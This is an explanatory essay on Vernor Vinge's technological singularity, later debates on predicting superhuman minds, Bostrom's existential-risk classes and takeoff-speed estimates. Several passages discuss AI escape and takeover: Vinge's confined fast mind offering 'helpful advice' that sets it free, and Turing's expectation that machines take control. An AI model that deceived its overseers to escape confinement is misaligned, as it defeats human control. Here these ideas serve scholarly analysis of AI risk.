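# Catastrophe scenarios for a post-human era, from Vernor Vinge to the present

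## Vinge's 1993 essay and the outcomes it listed

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more capable than human ones drive technical progress and older ways of predicting the future stop working. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*. The post-human era is the time after the singularity, when humans are no longer the most capable minds. Vinge expected it to begin within about thirty years. He listed human extinction as one possible outcome, but doubted that it was the worst.

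### The author and the occasion

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University and left in 2000 to write full-time, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. Two of his novellas won Hugo Awards, and Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) credits him with introducing the concept of the Singularity. He had written about the subject in fiction long before the essay. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" included a direct link between brain and computer.

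Vinge presented the essay at a symposium on speculative technology that NASA's Lewis Research Center held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30–31 March 1993. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), also include papers on Mars rovers and rocket engine simulators. The organisers had looked for keynote speakers with major contributions in two different fields. These speakers included Vinge and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had also worked on space tethers. Vinge's paper was about the next thirty years, while the symposium's purpose, according to NASA's catalogue record, *Vision 21* (1993), was to stimulate thinking about the sciences that space exploration would need over the next thousand years.

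### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge's central claim was that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that this change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He saw four ways this could happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that the user would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He was more confident in the outcome because there were several routes to it, and if one failed, the others would still be open.

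Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for enhancing people or joining them to computers instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought this was very likely the easier approach, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest development problems. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. His research proposals ranged from allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments to giving the developing brains of animal embryos a high-bandwidth connection to simulated neural structures.

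Vinge based his date mostly on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing "in thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He still found that range reasonable in 2003, in comments that a later anthology printed with the essay as *Technological Singularity* (2013).

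Vinge's argument for a runaway in machine intelligence rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which can test a change only by letting events play out in the world. Humans can try out a "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace people in the same way. They could also create still more intelligent machines, on a still shorter time scale. He called the event the Singularity because from then on, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb.

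Vinge named his forerunners, including the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and Ulam's friend John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of computing. The word "singularity" goes back to Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He was summarizing the conversation rather than quoting it, and he did not say which of them put it that way. Vinge noticed that the sentence does not refer to machine minds, and he took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress.

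I. J. Good, a British mathematician, supplied the mechanism. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the concept, which Locus credits to Vinge, because of a paper he published in 1965 while he held research posts at Oxford and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because it makes control depend on instructions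 that only an already cooperative machine would give honestly.

Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Others had explored these consequences further than Good, and earlier. According to the timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control.

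Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. At an August 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, a minority of participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case computers could fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. If they were right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s and superhuman intelligence never to emerge.

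By 2003 Vinge thought this discussion had missed the strongest objection, that people might build powerful enough hardware and still fail to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Going from one unit of hardware to a thousand would then help as much as going from a thousand to a million. Each further step in ability would need a larger gain in hardware, so Good's intelligence explosion might peter out.

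### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He reasoned that every advance in automation gives its users such an advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. He also did not think that people could confine a superhuman machine, or bind it with built-in rules, without making it less capable than its unrestricted rivals. Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) described the prospects of nanotechnology, believed that such safeguards could work.

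Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are shut in your house with a limited data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. At that ratio, a year for you is about half a minute for them. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs faster. He added that such a mind would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, which at the same ratio is tens of thousands of years of its own.

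Strong superhumanity is a mind that is better in kind. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what that would be like, and reached for a dog:

> Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?

A dog's mind running at very high speed would only produce more dog thoughts, unless somebody rewired it first. People might be to a strongly superhuman mind what dogs are to people, in which case no amount of extra time would let them catch up.

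Not everyone in the symposium's panel discussion accepted the distinction. Geoffrey Landis, the moderator, asked why machines that learn from the real world should become smarter and not just faster. Moravec replied that a machine that is like us but faster is smarter. He said people can handle almost arbitrarily big problems if they have enough paper and sharp pencils, but they run out of time. Landis objected that relativity would still have been an impressive achievement if Einstein had needed fifty years for it.

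Vinge's example of a very fast dog suggests that speed adds little to a mind that has no means of building on its own results. Humans do have such means, including Moravec's pencils, so a very fast person would presumably get much further than a very fast dog. The example does not settle whether that person would ever reach a limit. Vinge believed that most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the post-human era would come from thinking about the strong kind.

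### How bad the post-human era could be

Having decided that nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, Vinge asked "just how bad could the Post-Human era be?" His answer was "pretty bad". The passage that follows is short and runs from extinction to things he found scarier. Two further outcomes, one of them hopeful, come later in the essay, where he discusses intelligence amplification and the best that people could ask for. Together they make this list:

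- **Extinction.** The physical end of the human race is the first possibility he mentioned.
- **Governments with no need of citizens.** Vinge credited this to Drexler, who had said of nanotechnology that, given all it can do, governments might simply decide they no longer need their people.
- **Human-equivalent minds as components.** Larger minds and automated devices would still have uses for parts about as intelligent as a person. Some of these parts might do nothing except process signals, and would be "more like whales than humans". Others might be very human-like, but with a one-sided dedication that would put a person of our time in a mental hospital.
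- **An amplified elite.** If intelligence amplification works on individuals, the people who get it first may stand far above everyone else. One of Vinge's informal reviewers had pointed out that this "creates a rather sinister elite".
- **Humans as their own successors.** In the best case people themselves become the superhuman minds, remember where they came from, and treat kindly those who choose to stay as they are.

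Vinge introduced the component minds by asking readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. Some of the cruder physical abuses seemed implausible to him as a model for how superhuman minds would treat humans, but he added "yet...." and left the sentence unfinished. He seems to have been disturbed that the component minds, each a specialised part of a larger mind, might be the closest thing to humanity left in the new environment, even though none of them need be a flesh-and-blood human.

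Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a clearly safer approach, because people would take part in it themselves, but he concluded only that it might give them more options. The prospect of an amplified elite troubled him because, he argued, millions of years of evolution have led humans to see competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might possibly be much more benign than one that started from "fang and talon". Even the egalitarian version, in which the Internet wakes up along with all mankind, could be seen as a nightmare, he wrote, citing Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*.

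Vinge also saw problems with the best case. It would include immortality, or at least a life as long as the universe can be made to last. But a mind that stayed the same size would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. It would therefore have to grow, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the soul it used to be. Strongly superhuman minds would also exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and pieces of a self could be copied or merged. He wrote that this future fitted people's happiest dreams from one angle and was a lot like his own worst case from another, and he did not choose between the two views. Good and evil as people understand them presuppose separate, stable minds with only limited communication between them, and he did not expect those conditions to last.

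Readers of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, which ran the essay in its Winter 1993 issue, probably saw less of this. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a shortened text that is apparently the magazine's version, omits Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", the maxim that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you, which the original mentions twice. It reduces the passage on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules that make robots safe and obedient, to an argument about built-in rules, without Asimov's name or Vinge's daydream of a willing slave a thousand times more capable than its owner. It also omits the whales and the unfinished sentence about physical abuse. These cuts remove some of the grimmest images, but also the one idea in the essay that suggests why a superior mind might be kind. Vinge restored the rule in the later reprint, but still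 could not find where Good had stated it.

Vinge did not regard the outcome as fixed. He wrote that people are the initiators and that even the largest avalanche starts from small things, so people have some freedom to set initial conditions that are "less inimical than others". He conceded that the right nudge may not be clear. His list gives little help in finding it, because it hardly explains how any of the outcomes would come about. He gives extinction one sentence, without saying what would kill people or why. His remark about governments is in a parenthesis, and he does not explain how the elite would take or keep power. The following sections examine these mechanisms.

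## Whether anyone can foresee what follows superhuman intelligence

Vinge listed possible outcomes although he doubted that anyone could foresee the post-human era. He wrote that science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Elsewhere he went further, saying that things beyond the singularity are completely unknowable.

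If that were strictly true, his list would be worthless, because nobody could argue that extinction is more or less likely than a golden age, or that any precaution would help.

### The goldfish

Vinge argued by analogy that people cannot foresee the post-human era. In 1993 he compared the coming change to the gap between humans and "the lower animals", and he later settled on the goldfish as his example. In a 2008 conversation published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he remarked that a goldfish could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon. More facts about interviews would not help the goldfish, because it lacks the kind of mind that could use them. If the gap between post-humans and people is like the gap between people and goldfish, more facts would not help people understand the post-human era either.

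The analogy implies both that the gap will be that wide and that understanding fails completely across such a gap. Vinge's critics mostly disputed the claim about understanding.

### The 1998 symposium

Robin Hanson, an American economist, thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join a two-week discussion in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Hanson had also invited Good, Drexler and Moravec, but none of them sent a comment.

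Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever match a human mind, but this time critics most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, began by separating three ideas that people were combining under the word "singularity": extremely fast technical progress ("verticality"), the creation of minds greater than human ones ("superintelligence"), and the impossibility of knowing what comes afterwards ("unpredictability"). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but a very fast transition to superintelligence could still lead somewhere foreseeable.

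Bostrom doubted that the post-human world would be unpredictable, and thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. The claim is very strong, because it rules out any knowledge of that world. Anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since they could not predict the effects of their actions. Bostrom also thought that people could predict some things. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour.

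He then argued that people might predict much more than this:

1. People will create the superintelligences, or will become them, so people can influence what these minds value.
2. A superintelligence will have technology advanced enough to make the world conform to its values.
3. It will not change its most basic values. Bostrom thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and take up some worthier goal. At most, that would be a law of human psychology.
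4. So to predict the post-human world, it is enough to work out which values its creators will hold.

Each plausible value has an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Bostrom's "track hypothesis" is that the future contains a number of tracks, each leading to one attractor, and that once events are on a track, they will follow it to the end. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, except that it is hard to imagine why anyone would build it. A person who knew of that goal could predict much about the distant future without understanding any of the machine's thoughts.

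Bostrom accepted part of the goldfish comparison. He thought that even if people knew a superintelligence would fill the universe with pleasure, they might be unable to work out what physical arrangement would do that, or to imagine what living there would feel like.

Another contributor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, rejected the third step. Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a self-improving AI, argued that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it, so he thought it a bad idea to give them arbitrary goals. If he was right, a forecaster could learn little about the outcome from the creators' values and would need to know the moral truth instead. Yudkowsky admitted that this assumes a moral truth exists, and he later abandoned the view. He also argued that evolution, everyday physics and game theory would all stop being reliable guides,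 which would undercut Bostrom's appeal to economics. Yet he stated as fact that every intelligent species goes through a singularity, and that its final stage is rapid and complete.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson objected that the analogy assumes a single scale of intelligence, on which no creature can understand another far enough above it. He thought this contradicted theories of language, logic and computation, which distinguish sharply between fairly general systems, able to express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans gained general language long ago, which puts them among the general systems.

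Hanson thought a mind's ability to grasp the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. He pointed out that people had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought, and that groups already understand things that none of their members do. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", without a point where foresight abruptly stops.

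Damien Sullivan, another contributor, gave a version of this argument based on the fact that people can act as universal computers, machines that can in principle carry out any computation. A superhuman mind would then differ from a human one as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. In practice, though, memory and time limit what people can follow. A person with a pencil could in principle work through a superhuman mind's reasoning, but would not live long enough to finish. Hanson's argument therefore supports the hope of understanding superhuman minds in general terms, but gives much less reason to think that people could understand a particular plan in time to respond to it.

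Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that people can predict the future without understanding it. They need only give different probabilities to different possible futures, as they could before the 1996 American presidential election. He thought physics and mathematics already ruled out some futures, since even a dominant AI could not signal faster than light or copy an unknown quantum state. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, on which several of the outcomes on Vinge's list depend.

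On the mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney argued that even insects do fairly well at predicting more intelligent beings. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it avoids people as it avoids other large animals, and so it gets the one fact it needs roughly right. People might likewise predict the few things about post-humans that bear on their own survival. But butterflies avoid large animals because natural selection produced that behavior over countless generations of encounters with them. Birds on remote islands had no such history, and they often let the first sailors walk up and kill them. Like those birds, people would have no experience of what they were meeting, although they can at least reason about superhuman minds beforehand.

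### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He made the milder claim that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and general relativity, where it marks the place at which a simple, smooth model fails and a description is still possible but must be more complicated.

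Vinge had also come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition because far more was going on below the level of consciousness. He called this situation "fairly imaginable".

He kept the strong claim as an intuition but speculated anyway. He wrote that if the transition turned out to be slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death.

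In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Hanson now thought they really disagreed about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of progress could produce a world that is very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected such a world within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Nine days later Hanson gave up on the attempt at a focused debate, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

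In 2008 Vinge told Orban that he was still more inclined than most people to believe in an "event horizon". The term refers to the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has used the same term for Vinge's school of thought, to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's theory of accelerating change.

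But Vinge also told Orban how Moravec had replied to him at a conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because a participant would find the change smooth and intelligible. "I intend to ride that curve," he said. Vinge accepted that his claim might be moot for people who become more intelligent along the way. This is little comfort to people who remain as they are, who have the most to fear from several of the outcomes on Vinge's list.

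### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

If people can partly foresee what follows superhuman intelligence, it makes sense to sort the possibilities. At the symposium, Mitchell Porter proposed listing the assumptions on which scenarios differ, giving each an axis, and looking for empty cells in the resulting grid. Vinge liked the idea and added that a science fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell.

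*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The harm has to be global and beyond recovery. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom sorted these risks into four classes. He took the names partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and partly from the title of the philosopher John Earman's book on singularities in general relativity.

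- **Bangs.** Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act. Bostrom's examples include nuclear war and an engineered virus.
- **Crunches.** Human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. By "posthuman" Bostrom meant highly enhanced beings that people might one day become, with much greater abilities and longer lives. A crunch would follow if civilisation collapsed and the survivors could not rebuild because their ancestors had used up the accessible coal and oil.
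- **Shrieks.** People or their successors do reach some form of posthumanity, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. This could happen if one uploaded mind, or one intolerant world government, imposed its preferences on everyone else.
- **Whimpers.** A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value, or achieves only a minuscule part of what it could have. Competition might bring this about by eliminating everyone who spends resources on anything unproductive.

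Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, and that shrieks had a substantial probability. He said that, in his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25%. Someone who strictly believed in the opaque wall could not have given a figure.

The table places Vinge's outcomes in these classes. It includes the case in which superhuman intelligence never arrives. Vinge thought people would probably see this future as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a future much like this in 1969.

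| Vinge's outcome | Nearest class | Problem with the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Bang | Machine minds from Earth might survive |
| Governments with no need of citizens | Shriek, or bang if everyone dies | It might happen in only some countries |
| Human-equivalent minds as components | Whimper | It need not be gradual, and the larger minds might flourish |
| An amplified elite | Shriek | Other people might catch up |
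| Humans as their own successors | None, if it goes well | The successors might stop caring about what people value now |
| No superhuman intelligence | Crunch | Life might be very pleasant |

Even human extinction can be hard to classify in Bostrom's scheme. His definition of a bang requires all intelligent life from Earth to die out, but a superintelligence that killed every human would itself be intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom nevertheless listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs and a flawed one among the shrieks. In a footnote, he decided that a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. The classification therefore depends on which machines count as humanity's successors, and people who welcome such successors will judge that differently from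 people who do not.

Another reason the component minds fit badly into Bostrom's classes is that the classes measure how much of its potential a whole civilisation achieves, whereas Vinge worried about what might become of the minds at the bottom of it. A civilisation of magnificent minds with servile ones inside them could achieve a great deal and still be the world he feared.

The disagreement over Stent's golden age is more about values than facts. Vinge and Bostrom could both expect the same comfortable, permanent plateau, but it would be an existential disaster under Bostrom's definitions.

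Whether a future is a shriek also depends on what is desirable, and Bostrom conceded that nobody can identify shrieks without knowing that. Vinge had doubted that human ideas of good and evil would fit the post-human era. His unknowability claim therefore still applies to judging the future, even where people can predict it. A later scheme has the same problem with its class of "flawed realization", in which civilisation reaches technological maturity in an irredeemably flawed way. Goff (2025) observes that the definition of "flawed" is necessarily subjective.

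### How much a goal reveals

Bostrom's best reply to the opaque wall was that we can predict what a superintelligence will do from its values. In chess, for example, an amateur who plays a strong program can be almost certain of losing, because the program aims to win and is good at it. But the amateur cannot reliably predict its next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the program.

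The amateur's kind of knowledge may be enough to judge whether a catastrophe is likely, but it is much less useful for preventing one. Even if the jailers in Vinge's thought experiment know that their fast-thinking prisoner wants to get out, they still have to recognise which piece of helpful advice will let it escape.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends forecasts of this kind with the example of a nuclear bomb wired to an unpredictable radioactive trigger. The result will be devastating, even though nobody can say when the bomb will go off. This is a fair answer to the idea that uncertainty about details rules out confidence about anything. But people are sure about the bomb because they have seen what nuclear weapons do, and in 1993 nobody had comparable experience of superhuman minds.

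It is much harder to predict what a superintelligence will do from its goals if nobody knows what those goals are. In 1998 Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. By 2002 he was listing wrongly specified goals as a cause of both bangs and shrieks. If such mistakes are likely, a forecaster can no longer consider only the fairly few values that influential people might plausibly hold, because a mistake could produce almost any values. Bostrom had found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build the park-bench machine, but it is easier to imagine someone building it by accident.

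The track hypothesis also assumes that whoever holds the winning values is free to act on them. Bostrom's own account of whimpers casts doubt on this, because in a competitive world, agents that spend resources on what they value lose ground to agents that spend everything on competing. He thought the only way to prevent this might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. Without one, a forecaster would learn more by asking what competition rewards than what anyone wants.

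Some predictions about a superintelligence can be made without knowing its goal, provided that they hold for a wide range of goals. Bostrom's sphere of colonisation is an example. Matter and energy are useful for making park benches, producing pleasure or proving theorems, so superintelligences with very different aims might all spread through space. But a superintelligence that wanted exactly one park bench would have no obvious reason to leave Earth. Anyone who argues for catastrophe in this way therefore has to show that real machines are likely to have open-ended goals.

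## How the speed of the transition affects human control

The transition from a world that humans run to one containing superhuman intelligence is called a hard takeoff if it takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff if it takes years or decades. Its speed matters for control because people can test machines, notice mistakes and change course only if events move slowly enough. By late 1998 Hanson had concluded that he and Vinge mainly disagreed about timing.

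Vinge (2005) described hard and soft takeoffs in a talk to a computing conference. He thought a hard takeoff, lasting a few days or even a few hours, sounded "tailor made for nightmares". A soft takeoff might leave time to plan and "to create good feeling with the new entities".

### Why Vinge expected a runaway

In 1993 Vinge wrote that the singularity would probably arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution, because it would involve runaway growth in intelligence. He wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine appeared, people would already be in the post-human era.

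Vinge argued, by comparison with evolution, that machine simulation would outpace human forethought just as forethought had outpaced natural selection. A mind a million times faster than a person's, like the prisoner's in his thought experiment, would do about 2,700 years of human thinking in one day.

Vinge also expected little warning of the runaway, and thought the event that set it off might surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and "we were just tweaking some parameters".

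In 1998, Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He worried most about a hard takeoff during an arms race, which he thought might cause human extinction.

### Easy gains and slow experiments

Hanson's objection at the 1998 symposium began with an engineer whose job is to make itself 1% smarter. If that job stays equally hard, the engineer finishes each round sooner than the last, and its intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson thought the assumption was wrong, because people make the easiest improvements first. Students become better at learning as they learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Computers had made chip designers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components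 on a chip, had not sped up because the design problems also got harder.

He also argued that if faster minds make some kinds of work cheaper, the economy gains once but does not necessarily grow faster from then on.

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, accepted that weak superhumanity would probably come soon after human-level AI, since people could run the machine faster. He doubted that strong superhumanity would follow quickly, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level minds and have not yet built anything smarter. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world, it would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

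More's point about waiting is strongest outside the laboratory, where drugs need trials and factories have to be built. It applies less to AI research, because most of the experiments run on computers. An automated researcher has to wait for computing time, but better software can shorten the wait. AI might therefore improve very quickly inside a company while the rest of the economy changed at the slower pace More described.

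### A growth model

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford told the same symposium that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity. A formula gives the strength of resistance needed.

Let A be the ability of AI systems, and suppose that these systems do all the research that improves them. More able systems do more research, which multiplies the growth rate of A by A^λ, where λ is the return to research effort. But good ideas become harder to find as A rises, which multiplies the growth rate by A^(−β), where β measures how fast they get harder. Together:

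growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate is expressed as a proportion of A, like an interest rate, and the constant k sets the starting pace. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate increases as A rises, as Vinge expected. Hanson's examples suggest that β is at least as large as λ. In all three cases in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before.

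| | λ−β = 0.5 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | Under 3.5 years | Never | Never |

In the first case, the doublings shorten so quickly that the whole infinite series takes about 41 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something outside the formula would have to stop the growth before then. The first two doublings take half of the 41 months and increase ability only fourfold, so for most of the period people would see fast but unremarkable progress. The three cases are also identical for the first year, and an observer would not see a clear difference until about the twentieth month, when the second doubling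 ends in the first case.

The starting pace matters as much as the exponent. With λ−β at 0.5, the series fits into Vinge's "month or two" only if the first doubling takes about two weeks. But if the first doubling takes one day, even the third case reaches a thousandfold gain in 75 days. People could therefore face a hard takeoff even if Hanson is right that ideas get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them.

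### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out computing power. The 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI research as needing both cognitive labour and computing power. If a million automated researchers had to share one data centre, most of their ideas would go untested.

How much this slows progress depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a parameter ρ. When ρ is negative, a fixed supply of one input limits output however much of the other there is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, considers the case where ρ is −0.2. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This limit is not reassuring, because at 30 times the present pace a year's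 progress would take about twelve days.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out further gaps. They use a version of the formula that economists first wrote for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply that number by orders of magnitude in a few years, far outside anything economists have observed. The formula also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, but some discoveries have to wait for others, so even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Finally, it treats smarter researchers as equivalent to more researchers, although infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve very little.

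### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers usually combine the two parameters into one number, r = λ/β. If doubling the total research effort so far doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. The feedback speeds up when r is above 1 and dies out when r is below 1. A "software intelligence explosion" is this accelerating feedback on a fixed stock of hardware, driven only by better algorithms, training methods and data.

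Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares the speed of software progress with the growth of the research workforce behind it. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. Forethought shortened its estimate to about six months to allow for improvements that this figure misses. Software seemed to be improving faster than the research effort was growing, which suggests that doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency. If so, the first systems able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months on the same hardware. Forethought thought that more efficient software could ease the two main obstacles, which are training runs that take months and limited computing power for experiments.

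Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, also got central estimates above 1 for image recognition, game-playing methods and language models, but their ranges were wide and included values below 1. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas from other fields. For instance, the design of today's language models uses a technique that draws heavily on work in image recognition.

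Their second method used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In a typical year, software efficiency roughly tripled, while spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight in research, r is just below 1. But if hardware were fixed, only labour would grow, so Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates to a third, labour's share of the weight, which put all of them below 1.

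Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that software efficiency improves about tenfold a year rather than threefold, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. On the OpenAI figures, tenfold progress would roughly double r to 2, or about 0.7 after the cut for fixed hardware. The reduced figure would exceed 1 only if progress were more than thirtyfold a year, which is still within Epoch AI's range.

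However, some of what looks like software progress may come from larger training runs. In one comparison, the transformer, the design that most language models now use, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Researchers who invented such a design without larger computers would gain much less from it. The article therefore leans against a software intelligence explosion, but still gives about a 15% chance to a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within one year.

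Better training data might avoid this limit, since it can improve a model without a larger training run, and the author thinks data drove most recent progress. Hardware probably won't stay fixed either. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. So a value of r below 1 on fixed hardware rules out one kind of runaway, but gives little reason to expect slow progress.

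### What the measurements show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests of AI models into one scale. Since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering came out, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without such reasoning have gained 6 points a year. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several growth curves predicted data the researchers had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. This could still be one of Hanson's one-time jumps, since a single good idea can make progress faster without making it accelerate any further.

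More direct evidence came in November from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

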